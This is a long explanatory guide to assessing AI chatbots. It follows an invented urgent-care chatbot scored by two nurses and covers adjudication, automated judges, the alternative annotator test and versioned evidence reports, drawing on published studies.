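The last four answers use gentle wording, such as "I'd feel much happier if you were in an emergency department right now." One nurse accepts this, while the other thinks a user looking for an excuse to stay at home will find one in it. The adjudicator finds no rule in the rubric that favours either nurse.

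The chatbot now has 150 + 8 = 158 passes, 38 fails and 4 open answers. Its pass rate will be 79 percent if all four fail and 81 percent if all four pass. Two more passes would be enough to reach 160, but all four answers raise the same question, so they will probably pass or fail together.

Averaging caused two errors here. It counted the 26 settled answers as 13 passes when only 8 deserved to pass, and it counted the 4 open answers as 2 passes although nobody had decided what the clause required. Averaging only the open answers would give exactly 160 passes, and the chatbot would meet its mark because of 2 passes that came from an unresolved disagreement.

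### Consensus or majority vote

Evaluators who use three or more assessors could save time by taking the majority's score instead of discussing disagreements. The best evidence on what they would lose comes from studies of medical images.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, then discussed every disagreement face to face until they reached consensus. Measured against that consensus, individual specialists caught between 74.4 and 82.1 percent of moderate or worse cases. Their majority vote caught 88.1 percent, and they identified the other 11.9 percent only through discussion.

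A separate group of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. According to the study's published version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), their majority vote caught 83.8 percent of the moderate or worse cases. It differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs. The most common reason, accounting for 36 percent of the differences, was that the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Marks caused by the camera accounted for 20 percent, and misclassified bleeding for 16 percent. Most of these mistakes are visible once someone points them out, so discussion had a good chance of correcting them.

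The comparison favours consensus because the researchers used consensus as the correct answer. A majority vote could at best match it, even where all three specialists had agreed on the wrong grade after discussion. The specialists also made the grade definitions more precise as they talked, and their disagreements became less common. The ophthalmologists didn't have those refined definitions, so some of their supposed errors may have been reasonable readings of the original ones.

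Duggan and colleagues avoided the circular comparison by using two independent panels of three radiologists. Each panel reviewed 1,100 chest X-rays, with members working first alone and then in anonymous online discussion. The researchers then measured agreement between the panels under three ways of combining the readings. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the six findings.

| Finding | Two individuals | Majority vote | Present if any reader saw it | Discussion |
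|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Moderate or worse fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Cloudy area in the lungs | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion worked better than a majority vote for fractures and fluid, but not for cloudy areas and nodules. Believing the one reader who saw a fracture worked as well as discussing it, because fractures are easy to miss but hard to deny once someone has found them. An evaluating body with a small budget can likewise accept one assessor's finding after a quick check when the criterion covers something plainly present or absent, such as a wrong phone number, but this would work badly for tone.

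The radiologists settled 88 percent of their disagreements within two rounds, but the answers they agreed on weren't necessarily correct. In one X-ray, some readers on each panel saw a collapsed lung and others didn't. After discussion, one panel agreed that the lung was collapsed and the other agreed that it wasn't.

The method used to settle disagreements sometimes hardly affects the result. Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer*, had two pathologists label dividing cells in tumours from dogs. Where the two disagreed, the researchers compared having them reach a consensus with having a third pathologist decide. The totals differed by 30 dividing cells out of about 13,900, or 0.22 percent. Software trained and tested on the two sets of labels scored 0.790 and 0.791 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

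One reason is that the pathologists rarely disagreed. They differed on only 1,268 of 39,868 cells (about 3 percent) in their first round of labelling, so no method of settling disputes could have changed much. The nurses disagreed on 15 percent of answers, and the chatbot's result is within a few answers of the pass mark, so the method could affect whether it passes. Two methods can also produce similar totals while labelling individual cells differently, if one adds as many cells to the count as it removes.

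Majority voting was slightly more consistent than either a single reader or a pair of readers with a senior adjudicator in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018). Readers with more than ten years' experience graded images of 129 eyes on a 12-step scale, and the researchers repeated each method on the same images to see whether the grades matched. However, majority voting left 11 percent of images ungradable, compared with 1.5 percent for the other two methods. If those images were the difficult ones, leaving them out would have made majority voting look more consistent than it was. Domalpally and colleagues recommend two readers and an adjudicator, mainly because this method loses so few images.

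### When adjudicators disagree

In most evaluations, one adjudicator settles each disputed item, and nobody checks the decision. Cecil and Freedman had two adjudicators judge some of the same items and found that the adjudicators often disagreed.

Their first reviewers included medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. The reviewers marked factual errors in chatbot answers section by section, and an AI model then did the same. The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudication, which they chose because something suggested an error:

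- The first reviewers disagreed about 402 sections.
- Only the AI model had flagged 389.
- In 35, nobody had found an error, although the researchers had instructed the chatbot to include one in the answer.
- In 8, the reviewers had found an error but the AI model hadn't.

The general practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834 sections. A separate group of fact-checkers, who had to look up published evidence, found errors in 596. The researchers combined these decisions with the sections on which all the first reviewers had agreed, and estimated that a typical first reviewer had caught about one error in five.

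The count of missed errors is probably somewhat too high. Under the guidelines, checking references wasn't part of the first reviewers' task, but the doctors could treat a nonexistent publication as a minor error. Some adjudicators also seem to have counted missing information as an error. Even so, the doctors reported a major error in 35 percent of their first judgments, which they made before reading any comments.

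Two doctors agreed on 81 percent of the 114 sections they judged, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67 percent of the 203 they judged. Alpha was only 0.05 for the doctors, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to 0.27, and the published counts give about 0.15 for the fact-checkers. The doctors' alpha is low because they found errors in almost every section. Both saw an error in 90 sections, and both saw none in 2. Two people who reported errors that often would agree about 80 percent of the time by chance.

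These figures don't show how often doctors would agree about ordinary chatbot answers, because the researchers deliberately chose sections with conflicting signals. An easier set would have produced more agreement. But adjudicators in most evaluations also see only the difficult items, so they may have similar trouble agreeing.

If the rates for doctors and fact-checkers applied to the invented example, a second adjudicator would decide roughly five to eight of the 26 settled answers differently. Changing two fails to passes would bring the chatbot to 160, even if all four answers the adjudicator left open failed. The range of 79 to 81 percent accounts for doubt about those four answers but not about the other 26. A second adjudicator could judge all 30 independently in a few hours at most, and the evaluating body should pay for this when a result is so close.

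Experts can nevertheless be much better at judging a dispute than at spotting errors unaided. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Among these claims, the researchers hid some with known answers, most of them containing planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. In later rounds, an AI system that disagreed with the current label had to submit its evidence, and a specialist compared this with the existing reasons for the label. After four rounds, accuracy reached 90.9 percent.

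Part of that gain probably came from the AI systems, which became more capable from round to round and did much of the searching. The experiment also used planted errors, which have definite answers, unlike the question of how gently a chatbot may tell someone to go to hospital. It is good evidence for asking adjudicators to compare written reasons when the facts are in dispute, but it provides little evidence about disputes over values.

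### The case for keeping dissent

Some researchers object to forcing every item into a single label. Schaekermann and colleagues explain that Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, in their work on crowdsourced labelling, attribute disagreement to the labellers, the material and the instructions. On this view, discarding disagreement also discards evidence about the material and the instructions. One of the sleep technologists likewise thought that truly subjective cases should be recognised as such. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that Forum AI's single labels remove ambiguity that may be meaningful. They plan to mark contested cases so they can test whether an AI model can identify cases where certainty is unwarranted.

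The disagreement between the two nurses is useful in itself. If one of two professionals doesn't read a sentence as an instruction to go to hospital, some users probably won't either. The developer could reword those four answers whichever nurse is right, but would have no reason to if the table listed them only as passes.

A compliance decision requires a verdict. A hospital must either offer the chatbot to patients or not, even when the nurses assessing it disagree. If the evaluating body publishes only the spread of opinion, each reader has to turn that spread into a decision, and a developer will choose the interpretation that favors its product.

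The body can keep dissent and still reach a verdict if it decides in advance how to count open answers. It could count them as fails, reasoning that the developer has to show that its chatbot does what the policy says it "must" do. The chatbot would then have 158 passes and fall short of the pass mark. Or it could give the developer the benefit of the doubt and count them as passes, and the chatbot would pass with 162. Either rule is defensible if the body chooses it before scoring, but once the count is known, choosing a rule means choosing whether the chatbot passes.

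The evaluating body in the example had set no such rule. It could ask the developer what the clause means, but the developer now has a reason to say that gentle wording is enough. It could also convene nine nurses and let them vote. A five-to-four vote would produce a verdict, but it would mainly show which view was slightly more common among the nurses the body happened to invite. If the body does this, it should have someone who doesn't know the count choose the nurses, and it should publish the vote with the minority's reasons.

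The body decides to leave the four answers open. It reports a pass rate of 79 to 81 percent, prints the gentle wording that divided the nurses, and states that the evaluation did not establish whether the chatbot met its 80 percent mark. A hospital that requires proof of compliance can treat that result as a fail. Before the next round, the body adds a rule on gentle wording to the rubric and another on how to count any answers left open.

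## Where automated judges can extend human assessment

The chatbot finished the first round within two passes of the pass mark, which is too close for 200 answers to settle. Even if the evaluating body ignores the four open answers, the pass rate could be about 5.5 points higher or lower depending on which answers the body happened to collect. Scoring another 2,000 answers would narrow that margin, but it would take the nurses ten times as long as the first round. An automated judge would be far faster, but the body first has to check that the judge catches the dangerous answers.

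### Who does what

In a sensible division of labour, people write the rubric and settle the reference labels for a first set of items. They then compare the automated judge's scores with those labels, and if they match well enough, the judge scores further items. People rescore a random sample of these, along with any doubtful ones, such as those on which two judges disagree.

Human labels have to come first. Goldfarb and colleagues fix Forum AI's editorial standards before tuning a judge, so they adjust the judge to fit the experts, never the reverse. A person also reviews each round of tuning.

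*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool from Singapore's government technology agency that tries three automated judges for each criterion and uses only those that reach a minimum level of agreement with human labels. If none does, the tool withholds the automated score and flags the criterion for human review. By default, people review 20 percent of the answers. Tan and colleagues warn that teams who test after every small update may skip this review and rely on the automated judge alone.

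The evaluating body could combine 200 human scores with 20,000 automated ones and still call its work human-led, provided that people read some of the current round's answers and the body would correct or withdraw the finding if those readers disagreed with the automated judge. If a judge scores a new version of the chatbot and nobody reads any answers, the evaluation is no longer human-led. It is an automated test that people designed, and the report should call it that. Forum AI's judges run on their own once calibrated, so their later results also count as automated tests unless experts keep checking samples.

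### Forum AI's judge

Goldfarb and colleagues use *F1* to measure how closely the judge matches the experts. F1 combines precision and recall. For a label such as "fail", *precision* is the share of the judge's fails that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true fails that the judge finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On test items that the company had not used for tuning, the judge's F1 was 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control, 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for political lean. The company's target was 0.70. These averages give common labels more weight. When all labels are weighted equally, F1 falls to 0.75 for source type and 0.73 for political lean.

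The company also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build judges of source quality without expert labels. The table compares how well each judge matched the experts.

| Measure | Forum AI's judge | Claude without labels | Codex without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
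| Average error on whole answers, out of 100 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The gaps are large, but the comparison favours Forum AI, which was testing its own product. The agents had only a minimal description of the task, so they invented their own scales from 1 to 5 and had to guess what the company counts as a bad source. They also had one round of revision, while the company kept refining its own judge. A fairer test would give the agents the written standards and withhold only the labels, to show whether the labels help. Even the company's judge had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts when ranking whole answers.

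### A judge that misses the failures

Suppose the evaluating body tries a judge on the 196 answers with settled reference labels.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should pass | 156 | 2 | 158 |
| Should fail | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Total | 174 | 22 | 196 |

The judge is right on 176 answers, or 90 percent, but it misses 18 of the 38 bad ones, so it would report a pass rate of 89 percent instead of 81 percent. Its F1 is 0.89 when common labels are weighted more and 0.80 when all labels are weighted equally, so it would easily meet Forum AI's target and the Singapore tool's minimum of 0.5. A judge that passed every answer would also beat Forum AI's target, with a weighted F1 of 0.72, but evaluators could detect the problem from its equal-weight F1 of 0.45.

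Real automated judges can fail in the same way. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge agreed with the author's safety labels on 72 percent of 54 items but missed all 11 that the author had labelled as risky. Answering "no risk" every time would have agreed with 80 percent of the labels. The test was tiny and had only one human labeller, but the overall agreement rate alone would have hidden the judge's failure to detect risk.

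Evaluators should therefore report a judge's *critical-miss rate*, which *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) defines as the share of serious cases that the judge rates as low-risk or harmless. The smallest judge in the paper missed 44 percent, and two better ones missed about 10 percent. The reference ratings came from a larger model, so these figures don't show how many failures people would have caught.

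A judge's miss rate is the share of harmful responses it fails to flag. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a judge against two safety experts on 270 responses. The judge missed 26 harmful ones. The paper's other figures imply about 195 violations in total, so the miss rate was roughly 13 percent. The paper describes it as one violation in ten, but 26 is about 10 percent of all 270 responses, including the harmless ones.

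### The alternative annotator test

There is no agreed F1 score at which an automated judge can replace a person. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose instead testing whether the judge matches a panel of people about as well as one of the panel's own members does.

1. At least three assessors independently score the same items, usually 50 to 100.
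2. The evaluator sets one assessor aside, say nurse A. For each item, the evaluator works out what share of the other assessors gave the same score as the judge, and what share gave the same score as A.
3. The evaluator counts how often the judge did at least as well as A, and how often A did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's rate is higher than A's rate minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
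5. The evaluator repeats this with each of the other assessors set aside, and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the assessors.

The size of the allowance can decide whether the judge wins. Suppose that on 100 answers the judge matches the other nurses better than A does on 8, A matches them better on 15, and they tie on 77. Ties count for both, so the judge's rate is 85 percent and A's is 92 percent. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 points for experts, which lowers A's rate to 72 percent, so the judge clearly wins even though A did better. The 10 points they suggest for crowd workers would lower A's rate only to 82 percent, and the judge wouldn't win because a 3-point lead could easily be chance.

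The judge therefore gets the largest allowance when it replaces the most qualified people. Calderon and colleagues reason that experts are expensive and sometimes unavailable, but they accept that the consequences of mistakes can also affect the choice of allowance. A small allowance makes sense when a mistake could mean missing a heart attack. That would be a demanding standard, since at allowances below 5 points, all four models they examined failed on every dataset except a set of restaurant reviews.

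At the suggested allowances, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, with some help from better prompts. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour questions, but the models struggled with shape. These models date from 2024. Newer ones may pass more often, but an evaluating body would still need to test each criterion separately.

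The test can also reward a judge for missing rare errors. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as pass and fail, a judge that always predicts the majority's score gets the best possible result. A judge that noticed a danger only one nurse had seen would do worse. In one dataset of summaries, 89 percent of the human scores for factual consistency were 5s. A weak model passed because it also gave mostly 5s, while stronger models gave a 5 only about 30 percent of the time. The paper offers a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, which would suit the urgent-care clause better.

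The evaluating body can't run the test properly with only two nurses. It would need a third to score at least 50 of the same answers independently. The adjudicator can't serve as the third because they saw mainly the disputed answers.

### Judges and clinicians in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated judges with six Rwandan clinicians. The judges and clinicians scored about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers, using 11 criteria and a five-point scale. The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

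The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent on 4 of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was usually harsher than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually more lenient. Combining judges raised the best result to 5 criteria, but only when the researchers chose the weights to fit the clinicians' scores. With equal weights, the combination was equivalent on 1 criterion.

Equivalence here concerns average scores, and a judge can have the right average while scoring individual answers quite differently from clinicians. The average kappa was 0.53 between judges, 0.32 between clinicians, and only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. Repeated runs of the same judge reached 0.90. The judges were therefore consistent, but clinicians did not share much of what they agreed on.

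The most worrying result concerned demographic bias. Nearly all the automated judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw possible bias in some answers, though they didn't always agree on which. The finding matters beyond Rwanda because *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) examined 49 studies and found none that had tested whether automated judges treat demographic groups fairly. Most of the judges' scores also differed more from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

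The clinicians were biased too, favouring answers written by other clinicians more strongly than the judges favoured answers from their own model families. But three of the judges favoured long answers much more strongly than the clinicians did.

The most expensive automated judge cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. At that price, even an imperfect judge can be useful for screening out very poor systems. Williams and colleagues used simple prompts, and better instructions or newer models might bring the judges' assessments closer to the clinicians'. The researchers also point out that a judge may sometimes differ from the clinicians because the judge is right.

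Judges have done better on narrower questions. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) reports 93 percent agreement between its judge and physicians, with a kappa of 0.85, on answers to patients' questions about surgery. The judge and the physicians used the same four clearly defined categories. The urgent-care clause is also narrow, so a judge is more likely to apply it well than to recognise demographic bias.

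### Giving the judge its instructions

The simplest way to instruct an automated judge is to give it the rubric that human assessors use. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND compared this with four more elaborate methods. They tested the methods on four sets of responses that experts had already graded, including school essays, biology answers and replies to harmful requests.

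| Method | What the judge works from |
|---|---|
| Single rubric | The whole rubric in one prompt |
| Metaprompting | A version of the rubric that a model has rewritten |
| List of items | One required element at a time, then a total |
| Criteria decomposition | Smaller criteria that a model has derived from the rubric, with weights |
| Prompt optimisation | Instructions that software has tuned on artificial examples |

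The single rubric was the best method overall. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points in the two tests that compared the methods statistically with a simpler or older judge. Rewriting the rubric could greatly increase the error, as when GPT-4.1 judged replies to harmful requests and its average error rose from 10 percent of the scale with the original rubric to 44 percent with the rewritten one.

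GPT-4.1 also did about as well as three non-experts on the biology answers, and slightly better than three others on the essays, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This supports replacing non-expert raters with automated judges, but the study didn't compare those judges with a second group of experts. Most of the models tested came from OpenAI, and none was a reasoning model. Dev and colleagues advise checking any judge against experts in the subject before using it.

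Tan and colleagues found that automated judges did much worse when they had to score several criteria in one prompt. This is compatible with RAND's result, because most of RAND's tasks required a single overall score. For the urgent-care clause, the evaluating body can give the judge the exact rubric the nurses used, which also makes the comparison fair because differences in scores can't come from different instructions.

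### When people see the judge's score first

Showing assessors the judge's score can save time, but their scores are then no longer independent. The teachers who stayed close to a wrong suggested grade are one example. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger one. Assessors and GPT-4o judged whether the passages cited in AI answers supported each sentence fully, partly or not at all.

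When people scored from scratch, they agreed with GPT-4o on 56 percent of 6,742 sentences. When they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, they agreed with it on 72 percent of 4,165 other sentences. The two sets covered different topics, so some of the increase may reflect easier material. People may also have deferred to the label or used it to catch their own mistakes, and the study can't separate these explanations.

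The original human labels contained mistakes. Another person, who saw neither label, rechecked a sample of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the first assessor. Among sentences that people had scored from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the first assessor 31 percent. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. Comparing an automated judge with one careless person can therefore make the judge look worse than it is.

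The Singapore tool shows reviewers a model's suggested label but makes them select a label instead of clicking "approve". This may make reviewers less likely to defer to the model, but their labels still aren't independent because they have seen its suggestion. The tool then uses these labels to assess which automated judges are reliable, so a judge may qualify partly because reviewers copied the suggestions of a similar model.

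The evaluating body should therefore measure an automated judge only against scores the nurses recorded, or labels an adjudicator reached, without seeing the judge's scores.

### Which answers to recheck

In the invented example, rechecking only the answers that the judge failed would make the pass rate less accurate. The nurses would change the verdict on the two good answers that the judge had failed, which raises the pass rate from 89 to 90 percent, but they would never see the 18 bad answers that it had passed.

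Adding a second judge and rechecking the cases where the two disagree helps only if they make different mistakes. In the TREC study, a second model agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the human assessors on the disputed sentences. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that four judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. The nurses therefore need to read a random sample of the answers that every judge passed. They would have to read about 300 and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the passes are wrong.

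The evaluating body can also use the 196 labelled answers to correct the judge's leniency:

corrected pass rate = judge's rate on new answers + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

If the judge passes 88 percent of the 2,000 new answers, the corrected pass rate is 88 + (80.6 − 88.8) = 79.8 percent. The correction works only if the new answers resemble the labelled ones, because a judge that passes too many answers about chest pain may pass too few about head injuries.

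The correction has its own uncertainty because it depends on the 196 labelled answers. Adding the 2,000 automated scores reduces the margin of error from about 5.5 points to 4.6, and having people score fewer than 100 more answers would reduce it by the same amount. The chatbot remains as close to its mark as before. With a judge this lenient, the evaluating body would do better to pay the nurses to score another 100 answers.

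## What a versioned evidence report must contain

A hospital considering offering the chatbot to patients may read about the evaluation months after the nurses finished scoring. By then the developer may have updated the chatbot, and nobody may remember why a particular answer failed. The evidence report must contain enough detail for the hospital to trace the headline figure back to the individual answers. In a *versioned* report, each edition has a number and old editions stay available, so people who quote a result can say which edition it came from.

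This is the entry for version 1.0 in the invented example.

| Part | Version 1.0 | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | At least 80 percent of answers to users with signs of an emergency tell them to seek urgent care | Readers taking the result as evidence about diet advice or over-referral |
| System and settings | The public chatbot on default settings, with its version number and the dates of collection | Someone applying the result to a later update |
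| Policy and rubric | The full clause, rubric 1.0 and the adjudicator's rulings on wording | The body quietly changing the standard to fit the scores |
| Items | 200 answers, how the body chose the questions, and which messages it replaced for lacking a listed sign | An easy set of questions passing for a typical one |
| Assessors | Two nurses, the dates of their licence checks and their declared interests | Unqualified assessors or hidden financial ties |
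| Original scores | Both passed 150, both failed 20, the first nurse alone passed 18 and the second alone passed 12 | Scores from after a discussion passing for independent ones |
| Agreement on the criterion | 85 percent; kappa 0.48, with an interval from about 0.3 to a little over 0.6; AC1 0.79 | The body reporting only the most flattering measure |
| Adjudication log | 26 decisions with reasons, giving 8 passes and 18 fails | Unexplained changes to scores |
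| Open disputes | Four answers with gentle wording, printed in full | An average hiding an unanswered question |
| Result and limits | 79 to 81 percent, with a sampling margin of about 5.5 points either way; compliance not established | Readers mistaking a close result for a clear one |

The four open answers and the sampling margin together put the true pass rate between about 73 and 86 percent. A report that gave only 79 to 81 percent would make the evaluation look far more precise than it was.

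Neither range allows for errors of judgment, which can be much larger. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) gives the example of TACRED, a dataset of labelled sentences. Its creators checked 300 labels and estimated that 6.7 percent were wrong. Another team later checked every label in the dataset and found that 23.9 percent were wrong. Most of the gap probably arose because the later team judged the labels differently, although the paper uses the case to argue for larger samples. The sampling interval for 300 labels runs only from about 4 to 10 percent. Readers can investigate such a gap only if they have the original scores and the reasons for each decision.

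An entry in the adjudication log can be short. Suppose answer 117 tells a user with chest pain to "get to a hospital". The entry lists both nurses' scores, the relevant rubric line, the adjudicator's provisional and final decisions, and a reason: "Fail, because nothing else in the answer says to go now." A reader who thinks that decision is too strict can count the answer as a pass and recalculate.

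*TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of whether language models follow professional codes of ethics, is a good example of how to report agreement. The researchers froze their scoring instrument before anyone had labelled the answers under test, and they reported agreement for each scale, with intervals. They also reported the annotators' agreement with one another separately from the automated judge's agreement with the adjudicated label. Agreement with an adjudicated label tends to be higher because adjudication removes some individual mistakes, so a report that gave only this figure would make the task look easier than people found it. On one scale, where a single label made up 98.2 percent of the annotators' ratings, kappa fell to 0. Because of cases like this, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends stating how common each label was. It also recommends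 stating who rated what and which ratings are missing.

### What published studies leave out

Researchers have often failed to explain how they settled disagreements. In 2023, Klie and colleagues found that 46 percent of the labelling datasets they examined reported adjudication unclearly or not at all. They suspected that their sample made the field look better than it was, because it favoured popular datasets.

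Two counts from June 2026 suggest that the problem persists. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent papers in which people judged long passages of AI-written text. Only 46 percent of the papers reported any agreement figure, and about 30 percent reported how the researchers had resolved disagreements. Among the papers that reported how disagreements were resolved, majority voting was the most common method (38 percent), followed by averaging (24 percent) and consensus (17 percent).

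*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The share of tasks with published guidelines doubled from 20 percent in 2018 to 2021 to 40 percent in 2022 to 2025, but reporting of how disagreements were settled barely improved. The model found no method of settling them for 77.4 percent of tasks in the first period and 75.6 percent in the second.

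These figures don't show that reporting has become worse since 2023, because each team chose its papers differently. The 75.6 percent also includes tasks where researchers averaged the scores, and tasks with a single annotator, where disagreement was impossible. More worryingly, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found less detail in papers that evaluate models than in papers that create datasets.

An evaluating body can keep the figures in its report consistent by calculating them all from one file of scores and repeating the calculations for each new version. Even careful researchers can lose track of their figures. Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph for reporting a human evaluation, with their own study as the example. They report 73 percent agreement on yes/no questions and a kappa of 0.54 in that paragraph, but 81 percent and 0.51 in their methods section, probably because the paragraph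 dates from an earlier draft.

### When a change needs new scores

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its July 2026 best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes when evaluators significantly redesign a test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug.

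This shows roughly how big a change was, but not whether the old scores are still usable. That depends on what changed.

| Change | What the evaluating body has to do |
|---|---|
| The model | Collect new answers and score them |
| The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Collect new answers and score them |
| The policy | Revise the rubric and re-score the answers, or collect new ones if the developer also changed the chatbot |
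| The rubric | Re-score every answer on each criterion that the change affects |
| The items | Score any additions, and publish the result with and without them |
| The panel | Have the new assessor score every answer, because a stricter or more lenient person can shift the pass rate |
| An undeclared conflict of interest comes to light | Replace that assessor's scores with someone else's |
| A miscopied score or an error in arithmetic | Correct it and recalculate |
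| A misspelt name or a wrong date | Correct it |

Changes to the model or its system prompt are the hardest to notice. NAAIMES warns that companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, so the model's name is not enough to identify what the evaluators tested. An evaluating body with ordinary accounts can't see the system prompt, but it can repeat a few of its questions just before publication. If the answers are very different, the chatbot has probably changed, although similar answers wouldn't prove that it hasn't.

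METR estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. When it added tasks to its test and switched to different testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models with the new setup. This was good practice because if METR had used the new setup only for new models, readers could not have told whether a higher score came from a better model or a different test.

The report also needs a change log, because a minor version change can have a large effect on the result. If a software bug had dropped ten failed answers from the count, fixing it would change only the last part of the version number but could reverse the verdict. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, kept a change log for the codebook they used to review research on AI evaluation, with columns for the version, date, change and reason. The first entry discloses that GPT-5.2 wrote the initial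 draft, and the next that one of the researchers corrected it, regenerated some sections and made substantial edits. An evaluating body should add a column for the effect on the result, even if the entry is "none".

### What test laboratories do

Laboratories that test food, water or building materials have long had to correct reports that customers already rely on. European Accreditation's *50.1 Question on Amendments to reports (ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.8.8)* quotes two rules for this from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory must clearly identify any changed information and, where appropriate, include the reason. A complete new report needs its own identifier and a reference to the report it replaces. According to a summary by NIST (2018), the US standards agency, a laboratory must amend an issued report through a further document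 and can't overwrite the original.

AsureQuality's *Understanding Amended Reports* shows how a testing company applies the standard. The company issues each amended report as a separate document that describes the amendment. A customer's request or an internal review can lead to an amendment.

An AI evaluation should copy these rules, but they leave two gaps. European Accreditation's *45.2 Question on Amendments to Test Reports* points out that the standard doesn't specify which reasons justify reissuing a report. The standard's maintenance group has also said that a new report doesn't have to show the changes from the one it replaces, so a reader might have to compare the two line by line.

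That may be acceptable when one customer holds both documents and knows why the laboratory issued the second. It is less suitable for a public evaluation, where the developer has an interest in the result and most readers will see only the latest edition. The evaluating body should always list the changes and say who requested them. If the developer requests an amendment, the body should publish the request even if it refuses to make the change.

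The body should keep each old version at its original address, unaltered except for a notice that links to the newer one. It can also publish a *hash* of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single score would change the hash, so anyone can use it to check that their copy matches the published version, though not whether the scores were right.

### Why version 1.1 re-scores everything

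Version 1.1 of the example clarifies the wording that led to 13 of the 30 disputes, which involved phrases such as "get to a hospital". The adjudicator has already decided those 13 answers under the clarified rule, so scoring the other 187 again may seem wasteful.

But the rule applies to those answers too. Both nurses might have read "have someone run you over to the emergency room" generously and passed the answer, in which case the adjudicator would never have ruled on it. The body searched the undisputed answers for similar phrases before publishing version 1.0, but the search could find only the wordings that someone thought to look for.

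Such errors are unlikely to cancel out, because the nurses agreed on 150 passes and only 20 fails. Suppose the clearer rule would turn 6 of the agreed passes into fails and 1 of the agreed fails into a pass. The chatbot would then have 158 − 6 + 1 = 153 passes. Depending on the four open answers, its pass rate would be between

153 ÷ 200 = 76.5 percent and 157 ÷ 200 = 78.5 percent

The chatbot would miss its 80 percent mark either way. Re-scoring only the disputed answers would leave the range at 79 to 81 percent, so the chatbot would still appear to have a chance of passing.

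The nurses therefore score all 200 answers again, in a new order and without seeing their earlier scores. In the example, no final label changes, and version 1.1 again reports 79 to 81 percent, with the same four answers unresolved. The change log entry is "Clarified when 'get to a hospital' passes; re-scored all 200 answers; result unchanged." Version 1.1 gives the agreement figures for both rounds because the nurses had read the adjudicator's ruling before the second.

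The body has also written a rule on gentle wording. It will apply the rule to new answers in the next round, as part of rubric 2.0, but not to the four open answers, because everyone involved already knows how those answers would change the verdict.

### Three sets of reporting recommendations

Three publications from 2026 cover much of what a report needs, but none requires a log of how people settled disagreements.

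Evaluation Cards are public records that combine scattered information about AI tests. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and drew up a checklist that covers a test from design to maintenance. Software fills in part of the checklist from public sources for about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Each card shows whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others.

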